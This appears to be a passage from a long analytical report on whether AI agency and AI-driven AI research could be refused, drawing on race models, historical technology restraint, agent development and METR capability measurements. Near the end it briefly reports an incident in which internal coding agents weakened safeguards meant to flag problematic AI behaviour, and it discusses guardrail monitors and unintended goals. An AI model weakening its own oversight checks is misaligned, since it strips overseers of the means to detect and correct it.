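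In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when firms must divide their resources between speed and safety, additional firms shift resources towards speed. With enough firms in the race, all of them continue even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win. If a firm could convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals would slow down too. Restricting resources such as computing power can backfire when there are few firms, because they would have spent some of those resources on safety.

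*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. This division is useful because courts can make companies pay for harm to others but cannot shrink the prize. The size of each part is an assumption about AI, though, and historical evidence can test only whether the general mechanism is real.

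### Rivalry between countries

The broadest test, Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), covers almost two centuries. It compares how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted 20 important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, with how far a few states dominated the world. Industries that stand to lose from a new technology usually lobby against it. Milner and Solstad argue that governments give in to this lobbying when the world is calm but reject it when they fear falling behind other countries.

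Milner and Solstad measured the concentration of power using each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. When power was less concentrated by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), per-person use of a new technology grew by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. Over ten years, use would grow by nearly three quarters instead of about half. Changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption, which suggests that rivalry was a cause and not just a result. They also studied Sweden's first railways, where politicians changed their policies because they were worried about growing international competition.

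This is good evidence for Dafoe's claim that rivalry speeds up adoption, but weak evidence about refusal. Milner and Solstad chose technologies that became widely used, so their data include none that the world turned down. The 80,000 observations also come from only 188 years, and the balance of power shifted decisively just a few times in those years. Anything else that changed around the same times could account for part of the effect.

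They add that their theory may fit cutting-edge and military technology less well. During the Cold War, the two superpowers cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology, which would have been harder with more powers involved. If AI is more like missile guidance than tractors, the number of leading countries may matter mainly because it determines how many have to agree.

### Three technologies with large benefits

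AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for direct evidence of refusal. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone might have profited from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of these cases. The first three columns of the table below follow AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

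| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back | Who would have gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments | Most of the world, in small shares |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, helped by accidents | Electricity customers, and people who would have breathed cleaner air |
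| Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards risk blame for harm but not for delay | People waiting for a vaccine |

These are rough guesses. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of the same studies, estimates that forgoing nuclear power costs some countries tens of billions of dollars a year. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports an estimate that the vaccine trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life.

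AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of cooling the planet at only $1–10 billion a year. Scientists rarely published on the subject until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, after which the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. Researchers had tried to start two outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither had gone ahead by March 2023. Governments would not deploy a technology so poorly tested, and opponents blocked the tests partly because nobody had shown it to be safe. This deadlock began to ease in May 2025, when a British government research agency announced funding for several small outdoor experiments.

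The global benefit is enormous, but no country could keep much of it. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year, but its rivals would benefit from the cooler climate too. In terms of the two-company example, the gain from the rival is close to zero. The case shows that a small community of scientists can hold back research for decades, but not that it could do so if one country were using the technology to get ahead of the others.

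Countries made different choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from it, AI Impacts notes, whereas the United States made new plants extremely expensive to build. Italy voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. The European's opinion piece *Italy’s nuclear return marks a victory for reason over fear* celebrates Italy's more recent reversal. Social constructionists would predict such lasting variety between countries with access to the same reactors.

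Italy could also do without nuclear power because it could burn gas or buy electricity from its neighbours. Refusal didn't put one utility at a disadvantage to another in the same country, since they all faced the same rules. It also made later refusal more likely. Engineers had been learning to build cheaper reactors, but this slowed from about 1970, when opposition and regulation reduced the number they built. Reactors stayed expensive, so later governments had less reason to order them. Hughes described how adopting a system makes it harder to abandon, and failing to adopt nuclear power similarly made it harder to adopt later.

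The vaccine case comes closest to having an enforced penalty. Manufacturers cannot sell a vaccine without a regulator's approval, and AI Impacts suspects that a company that infected volunteers against the rules might not have survived. Its competitors all needed the same approval, so none could gain by ignoring the ethics boards. But it is unclear how much a manufacturer would have earned by starting sales a month or two earlier, so manufacturers may have had little incentive to break the rules even without the penalty.

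AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show resistance to temptation. Much of the benefit of agents and automated research, by contrast, goes to the companies that have them and to their paying customers. Refusals in which somebody stood to gain at a rival's expense are therefore more informative about AI.

### Weapons, refrigerators and secret codes

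Nuclear weapons offered about as much advantage over a rival as any technology ever has. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which never produced a weapon. The bomb did spread despite efforts to contain it, as determinists say, but much less than well-informed people expected.

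Many of the countries that refused the bomb had a substitute for it. The United States promised to defend Japan and West Germany, so they had less to gain from building their own bombs. South Korea and Taiwan also depended on the United States for their defence, and American officials pressed them to stop when they began to pursue nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without the bomb accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* analyses bargains of this type, in which a country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. It finds that they can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

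South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, as its conflicts with its neighbours were winding down and its government was preparing to give up power. North Korea, already poor and isolated, accepted the penalties and tested a bomb in 2006. So the treaty works best on countries with a lot to lose. The five powers that already had the bomb when the treaty was written kept theirs, which fits Hughes's view that refusing a technology early is easier than giving it up later.

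The record on biological weapons is more mixed. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States could risk stopping because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and because germs are unreliable weapons that may infect the side that uses them. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet programme, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. His belief was false, but it had much the same effect as a real American programme would have. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a refusal that nobody can observe does little to reassure a rival.

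AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, as a plausible case that it has not investigated. The case is relevant because people gave up CFCs after decades of heavy use. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects everyone from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase them out and to restrict trade with countries that did not join. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, so customers could keep their refrigerators. When somebody in eastern China began producing a banned CFC again in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the atmosphere, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted.

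The agreement on CFCs is the clearest example of a joint refusal that held against commercial temptation. CFCs had a substitute, and the agreement had a penalty and a way to catch cheats. Cheats would be harder to catch with AI. AI Impacts observes that a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. A little cheating was also tolerable with CFCs, because the damage grew with the amount released. If one AI system could cause a global disaster, an agreement that stopped nearly everyone would not be enough.

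Encryption had none of these advantages. Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange private messages without first sharing a key. British government mathematicians worked out its main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but American academics discovered the same ideas independently within a few years and published them. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Officials lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

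Anyone could copy the software at almost no cost, and businesses needed it to take payments online. The harm fell on police and intelligence agencies. The companies that adopted the software bore almost none of it, so even a small gain was enough to make adoption worthwhile. The software that turns a language model into an agent is just as easy to copy, although the model itself may not be.

### Cloning, edited embryos and the Asilomar pause

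In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers around the world largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They agreed that a few of the most dangerous experiments should still not be done. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into binding guidelines for the research it funded, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

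The pause lasted only about seven months, so it is better evidence that a technology can be delayed than that it can be refused for good. It succeeded among a small number of scientists who knew one another, relied on the same funders and had no products to sell yet. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique commercially, was founded in 1976. Had the request come a year or two later than it did, it would have reached people with investors and a product to protect. But a refusal meant to allow time for containment rules does not need to be permanent, and this one gave researchers long enough to design them before the industry existed.

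Human cloning has stayed off the market for much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese scientists reported cloned monkeys in 2018. Companies now sell cloned dogs, cats and horses, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, and trying it would probably involve many failed pregnancies. Most people who want a child have better options, and a country gains no advantage over its rivals from a few cloned citizens. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that cloning is a weak counterexample to their argument about overwhelming advantages.

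Editing the genes of embryos is a harder test, because some parents might pay a great deal to spare their children a disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. By the start of 2026 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, had announced plans to research embryo editing. US law still prevents regulators from considering an application to try it in a pregnancy. Established laboratories have kept to the refusal, but some investors evidently expect it to end.

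Biologists have also tried to repeat what their predecessors did in 1974. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror life and decided to stop. They gave up research plans but no revenue, because nobody was close to building a complete organism and no company depended on one.

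### What a list of refusals can prove

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint. They include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned even though an attempt to ban it by treaty failed, and a computer network that the Soviet government cancelled. One objection is that developers dropped many of these technologies because they worked badly or cost too much. A nuclear-powered aircraft needs heavy shielding to protect its crew, and a government that decides not to pay for one is not necessarily showing restraint.

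Maas accepts that this explains some of his cases and that others came down to political infighting, but he warns against assuming it whenever a project failed. People remember the weapons that armies built and forget the proposals that were never built, so restraint is easy to undercount. People also tend to conclude that an abandoned project could never have worked. We can tell the difference by looking at what the people involved expected at the time. Kennedy's forecast shows that informed people once considered many more nuclear powers likely, but few of the cases on Maas's list have such clear evidence.

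Even a perfect list of refusals could not show how often refusal succeeds. Suppose that 40 of the 160 cases were real refusals of something valuable. Developers would have refused half the time if they faced the same temptation 80 times, but only 1% of the time if they faced it 4,000 times. AI Impacts also searched specifically for technologies that people had resisted, which is useful for learning how refusals work but not for estimating how common they are. Milner and Solstad's data have the opposite bias and underrepresent resisted technologies.

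A fairer sample would start with proposals, such as every weapon that a defence ministry seriously considered in 1960 or every product in an old industry forecast. Researchers could record how valuable each one looked at the time and then find out what became of it. They would also need to record who refused. In the cases above, the refusals that lasted despite strong temptation mostly involved governments, or scientists whose funders and colleagues could enforce a rule. None of the cases involves a private company that went without a lucrative feature for years while its rivals sold it. Such companies may have existed, but those that lost their customers and closed are unlikely to appear on any list of refusals.

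## How AI systems became agents

The argument over whether AI should be a tool or an agent began long before AI systems of either kind could do much. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (since renamed MIRI) for assuming that very capable AI would act on its own. He thought it could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. As he described them, tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but a tool then displays the calculation while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI. He also saw no reason why a program that only displays its results would deceive anyone.

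The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which he has since expanded. He accepted that people could build tool AIs, but he expected agents to be more intelligent and more commercially successful.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed with the picture of a single all-purpose agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of AI services that each had a limited budget of time and computing and a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, and people would decide how to combine them. Drexler argued that nobody needed a general agent to get the benefits, though he did not deny that somebody could build one.

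### Two arguments for agents

Gwern's economic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- People want results, and advice is only a step towards them.
- As AI gets faster and better, the person who approves each step causes more of the delay and eventually more of the mistakes.
- Markets and wars punish whoever is slower.
- Therefore agents will replace tools unless the agents are considerably worse.

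The second premise relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a job takes eight hours, seven for the AI's work and one for a person's approvals. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.7 hours, and approvals take up more than half of that. However fast the AI gets, the job still takes at least an hour. Gwern illustrates how people add mistakes with chess played by teams of humans and computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

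His argument about intelligence goes as follows:

- A system reasons and learns better if it can select what to examine, how long to compute, which data to collect and which software to use.
- These selections are actions, so methods that train a system to act well will improve them.
- An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so it can do anything a tool can.
- Therefore the best tool will be at most as intelligent as the best agent, and probably less.

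The economic argument has held up best in programming, where automatic tests can catch many errors and companies have handed most of the work to agents. It is less certain for personal agents. OpenAI at first sold its agents, called Dots, only to people paying $100 a month, because the agents used so much computing. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company opened them to $20 subscribers in December 2026, after making its models more efficient. It also cites a report that OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in that year. People evidently like having agents, but it is not yet clear whether they will pay enough to cover the cost of running them.

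The argument about intelligence took longer to come true, and only part of it has. Gwern counted attention mechanisms, which give some of a neural network's input more weight, as a kind of agency. That stretches the word, since a network with attention may only answer questions. The most capable language models of the early 2020s also learned mostly by predicting text, with little reinforcement learning. Gwern later added that he was struck by how well one of them, OpenAI's GPT-3, could imitate an agent.

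His prediction fits the reasoning models better. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and the models became much better at mathematics and programming. But a model that reasons for an hour and then prints an answer is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The lesson for someone who wants to refuse agency is narrower than Gwern's conclusion. Removing a system's ability to search and run programs also makes it a worse adviser, because those abilities improve its answers.

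Services much like those Drexler imagined now exist, but they run on general models. Dots send different tasks to different models, according to Forlini, and OpenAI sells companies an agent called Presence that gets only the information and access it needs for a particular job, such as settling billing disputes. The limits on these services are mostly in the harness, the software around the model, and a customer can loosen them without retraining a model.

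### The steps from answering to acting

In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and follow links in a text-only browser before it answered. OpenAI chose to give the model this small amount of agency with the stated aim of making its answers more accurate, because GPT-3 often made things up. Human judges preferred WebGPT's answers 56 percent of the time over those written by the people who had demonstrated the task. WebGPT couldn't fill in forms, but OpenAI warned that even searching and following links could have side effects, and that the risk would grow as models became more capable.

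In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google showed that developers could add agency through the harness, without any training. Their method, ReAct, prompts a model to write some reasoning, then an action such as a search, and to continue from the result. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained specifically for the task by 34 percentage points in a text game about household chores and by 10 in a simulated online shop.

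On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, a harness it had built to give ChatGPT current information and let it use other companies' services for tasks such as booking travel and ordering groceries. A week later Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer outside OpenAI, released a harness for GPT-4 called Auto-GPT. His program prompted GPT-4 to divide a goal into tasks, carried out the commands it wrote, gave it the results and prompted it for the next command.

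Auto-GPT attracted a huge following but often got stuck repeating the same steps. Small errors add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. An agent loop was easy to write in 2023, but it needed better models to be very useful.

Developers then trained models directly for agency. In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling to connect its models more reliably to other programs. It had trained the models to write requests in a fixed format that ordinary software could carry out. It advised developers using the feature to ask users for confirmation before a program sent an email, posted online or bought anything.

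On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of computer use, which let Claude view screenshots, move the cursor and type. The company wanted Claude to be able to use the software people already had, without a special connection for each program. Claude completed only 14.9 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, but this was nearly double the next best system's 7.8 percent. Anthropic meant Claude to act as an agent, but much of the range of programs it could use was a by-product of training on a few simple ones, including a calculator and a text editor. The company was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other programs.

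The coding agents of 2025 combined all this with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. OpenAI trained the model behind its agent Codex on real programming jobs, in which it ran tests repeatedly until they passed. The companies again chose agency, because they wanted programmers to be able to hand over whole jobs. But a model that has learned to persist with a task and recover from errors is also better at other work, so general agency was partly a by-product of selling help with code.

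Personal agents reached the public through OpenClaw, built by an outsider, Peter Steinberger, before the largest companies tried to offer them. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals, and *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he wanted everyone to have an agent working for them around the clock. The Jerusalem Post's *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent* describes the plan as part of an effort to earn money from something besides advertising.

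OpenAI launched its Dots agents three weeks later. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Each one has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). They also work with Slack and Microsoft Teams, as Capelouto (2026) notes in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*.

### Convergence or imitation

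The table shows when five developers first offered three of these abilities outside the company, including in limited tests. Alibaba and Zhipu are Chinese.

| Developer | Calling other software | Operating a screen | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2023 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | November 2023 | October 2024 | February 2025 |
| Google | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2024 |
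| Alibaba | August 2023 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Zhipu | October 2023 | October 2024 (phones) | July 2025 (a model to use in other companies' agents) |

All five companies had each ability within eight months of the first company to release it. Counting only these companies, and assuming the other four kept to the same schedule, a refusal by the first company would have delayed function calling by two months, computer use by three days and coding agents by two or three months. Start-ups would have shortened these delays. Cognition, for example, announced its coding agent Devin in March 2024.

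Computer use is the best evidence that companies developed agents independently. Zhipu introduced its phone agent three days after Anthropic's release, so it cannot have built the agent in response. But both companies could read the same research on agents that use browsers and phones, and both knew that competitors were interested in the idea, so they were about as independent as Bell and Gray were in inventing the telephone.

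Developers copied much of the rest from one another. In November 2024 Anthropic published a standard way to connect models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring. Alibaba adapted its coding agent from a program Google had published. In August 2025 DeepSeek, another Chinese company, made its models accept requests in Anthropic's format so that programmers could use them inside Anthropic's coding agent. When developers adopt one another's formats and standards, customers can switch between them more easily, which puts more pressure on any developer that leaves out a feature.

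OpenAI would almost certainly have released a personal agent even if Meta had not launched Muse. Dots look like a copy of Muse, and *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) presented them as a rival to it, but the three weeks between the launches were hardly long enough to design such a product. OpenAI had hired Steinberger in February, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* mentions reports from June that the company was rebuilding ChatGPT around agents and outside services. OpenAI also launched Dots at its annual developer conference. Meta's launch may still have affected how OpenAI presented and priced Dots.

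This record fits Dafoe's theory of competition better than a fixed order of invention, because competitors watched one another and followed quickly. But it does not rule out a fixed order. Doing so would require evidence from laboratories that had little contact with one another, and even the Chinese companies, which had trouble buying the best American chips, read the same papers as everyone else. The record is also compatible with social construction, since these companies wanted many of the same customers.

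### How far agency has come

The most widely used measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve to the results, in which the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

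A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long tasks take people, and the agent usually finishes them much sooner. The agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from even. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

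GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, according to the programming blog emptysqua.re, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth per year, compared with every seven months in METR's first study.

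Even specialists have found this hard to keep up with. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts had been too conservative. But METR's estimate had a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

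The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A tenfold increase in the horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

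Agents do far worse on the untidy work that companies give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at an 80 percent success rate, using internal data from OpenAI and Google and extrapolations from METR's results. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from a separate index of model ability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but errors in that index are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

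METR also tried tasks that need judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gwern's human approver is therefore disappearing first from work that software can check. Where success is harder to define, a person still catches enough mistakes to be worth the delay.

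### Programmes for less agency

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, has proposed an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. He and his colleagues describe the design, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They think agency requires intelligence, the means to act and a goal. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and have as little as possible of the other two.

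Scientist AI would have two parts. One would propose theories that could explain the data and estimate how probable each theory is, and the other would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their lies and ambitions. Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to explain. For example, it would try to explain why a salesman called a car reliable.

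Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. Suppose an agent proposes to change a hospital's software, and Scientist AI has three theories about what would happen. The first is 60 percent likely to be right, and under it the chance of harm is 0.1 percent. The second is 30 percent likely, with a 1 percent chance of harm. The third is only 10 percent likely, but with a 50 percent chance of harm. The overall chance of harm is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 50, or about 5.4 percent. A guardrail with a 1 percent limit would block the change, even though it looks safe under the most likely theory.

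In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, with about $30 million to develop this approach. He planned to start from existing open models. That takes far less computing than training new ones, but those models have already learned to imitate people, which the design is supposed to avoid. LawZero's budget is also tiny compared with those of the companies building agents, yet it has to keep up with them, at least in predicting harm, because a guardrail is useful only if it can foresee the consequences of what the agent does.

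With the guardrail, Bengio concedes part of Gwern's argument, because he assumes that other people will build agents. The guardrail could even make agents more attractive by reducing their risk. Bengio would rather nobody built superintelligent agents until someone has shown how to make them safe, but his design doesn't depend on everyone agreeing to wait.

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, ask developers for restraint instead of a new kind of AI. Their 2025 paper ranks systems by how much control people hand over, from programs whose output affects nothing else to programs that write and run new code by themselves. They argue that the risks to people rise with each step. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and people caught the error by checking other information.

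Within months of the paper's publication, coding agents were writing and running their own code, usually inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. Whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how tightly the sandbox restricts them and who can lift those restrictions. The limit that Mitchell and colleagues want developers to respect is therefore real, but it depends on product settings that are easy to change.

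### Wrapping a tool

Even if a developer builds a pure tool, somebody else may turn it into an agent. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers can separate calculating from acting, but they can also connect the two. If a program displays the best action, another program can read it and carry it out. Auto-GPT turned GPT-4 into an agent this way about two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

Scientist AI would be harder to turn into an agent, because it returns probabilities rather than plans. But an outsider could write a program that lists 50 possible actions, asks for the probability that each would lead to some goal, carries out the most promising one and repeats the process. A task of 20 steps would take 1,000 questions, which software could easily ask. A system that answers any question therefore stays non-agentic only while someone controls who can question it and what they do with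 the answers.

An owner that keeps its model on its own computers could limit the number of questions, refuse those that look like steps in a plan, or offer the model only as a guardrail that returns "allow" or "block". Each limit would also make the model less useful to honest customers. Most companies have instead helped outsiders build agents, because they earn money when outsiders do so. In September 2026 OpenAI began offering programmers the harness from its own coding agent, which they could connect to their own software.

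Still, wrapping a tool does not bring back every danger of an agent. The wrapped system acts without anyone reviewing each step, so it can do harm by mistake or on behalf of a malicious user, but it gets its goal from whoever wrote the wrapper. A model trained for months with reinforcement learning on long tasks might have picked up goals that nobody intended, and these would be much harder to find than a goal written into a wrapper. Developers who refused that kind of training would have less capable models and could not stop outsiders from building agents, but they might still prevent unintended goals, the problem that worried Bengio most.

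### What agents may do without asking

Developers converged on building agents, but they differ in who can use them and what the agents are permitted to do. Meta first offered Muse only to adults in the United States. Price initially limited access to Dots, which reached Britain and the European Economic Area in December. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse acts once the user has authorised a plan, and that a separate agent, Sentinel, checks that it does nothing unapproved.

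According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, OpenAI's earlier agent for ChatGPT asked before buying something or sending an email and was trained to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI says the agent handed the browser back to the user at login pages. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for this caution. In February 2025 Operator, an even earlier OpenAI agent, had embarrassed the company by spending $31 on a dozen eggs while working for a newspaper columnist.

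Many of the differences are now between settings of the same product. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT's connected apps choose between "Always ask" and an option that lets ChatGPT read information without asking. SiliconANGLE reports that companies can approve certain sensitive actions in advance. Anthropic's coding agent asks by default before it edits files or runs commands, but users can turn this off with an option whose name includes "dangerously". Auto-GPT already offered a similar choice in 2023.

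When the approval step is adjustable, cautious customers can keep it, as social constructionists would expect, but everyone else can remove it without asking the developer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had switched from checking every step to watching for trouble, which works only while they can recognise trouble in time. A bank or hospital that sets permissions for its whole staff could keep the approval step much longer than a programmer working alone, who can switch it off when busy.

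## How AI came to do AI research

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good argued that one sufficiently capable machine would lead to a rapid succession of better ones:

- An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.
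- Therefore an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's conclusion depends on a further assumption about how quickly the design work gets harder. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. If each new design takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second generation needs nine months and the third less than seven, and the total never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. If each design takes three times as much work, the second generation needs 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down, and Good's argument doesn't rule this out.

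Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But in a 1998 note, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, so he had come to explain self-improvement by competition, much as Dafoe later would.

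### Who sets the tasks

People use "self-improvement" to mean three things. The first is assistance, where AI speeds up human researchers, for example by finding a bug in their code. The second is delegated research, where people set a task, such as running an experiment, and AI carries it out. The third is self-directed research, where AI also chooses the tasks.

When AI only assists researchers, the research stops when people go home. Agents doing delegated research can work through the night, but they eventually run out of tasks. Self-directed research has no such limit, so it comes closest to what Good described.

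However, setting agents' tasks does not guarantee control over how they do them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### From architecture search to agents that edit themselves

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google automated one part of AI research, the design of a neural network's layout. One network proposed layouts, their software trained a network with each layout and measured its accuracy, and reinforcement learning used the results to improve the proposals. They tried 12,800 layouts on 800 graphics processors, and the best one did slightly better than the best comparable human design.

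The method could only combine building blocks that Zoph and Le had chosen. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that trying layouts at random could do about as well as the leading search methods, so much of the credit for such results belongs to the people who chose the building blocks.

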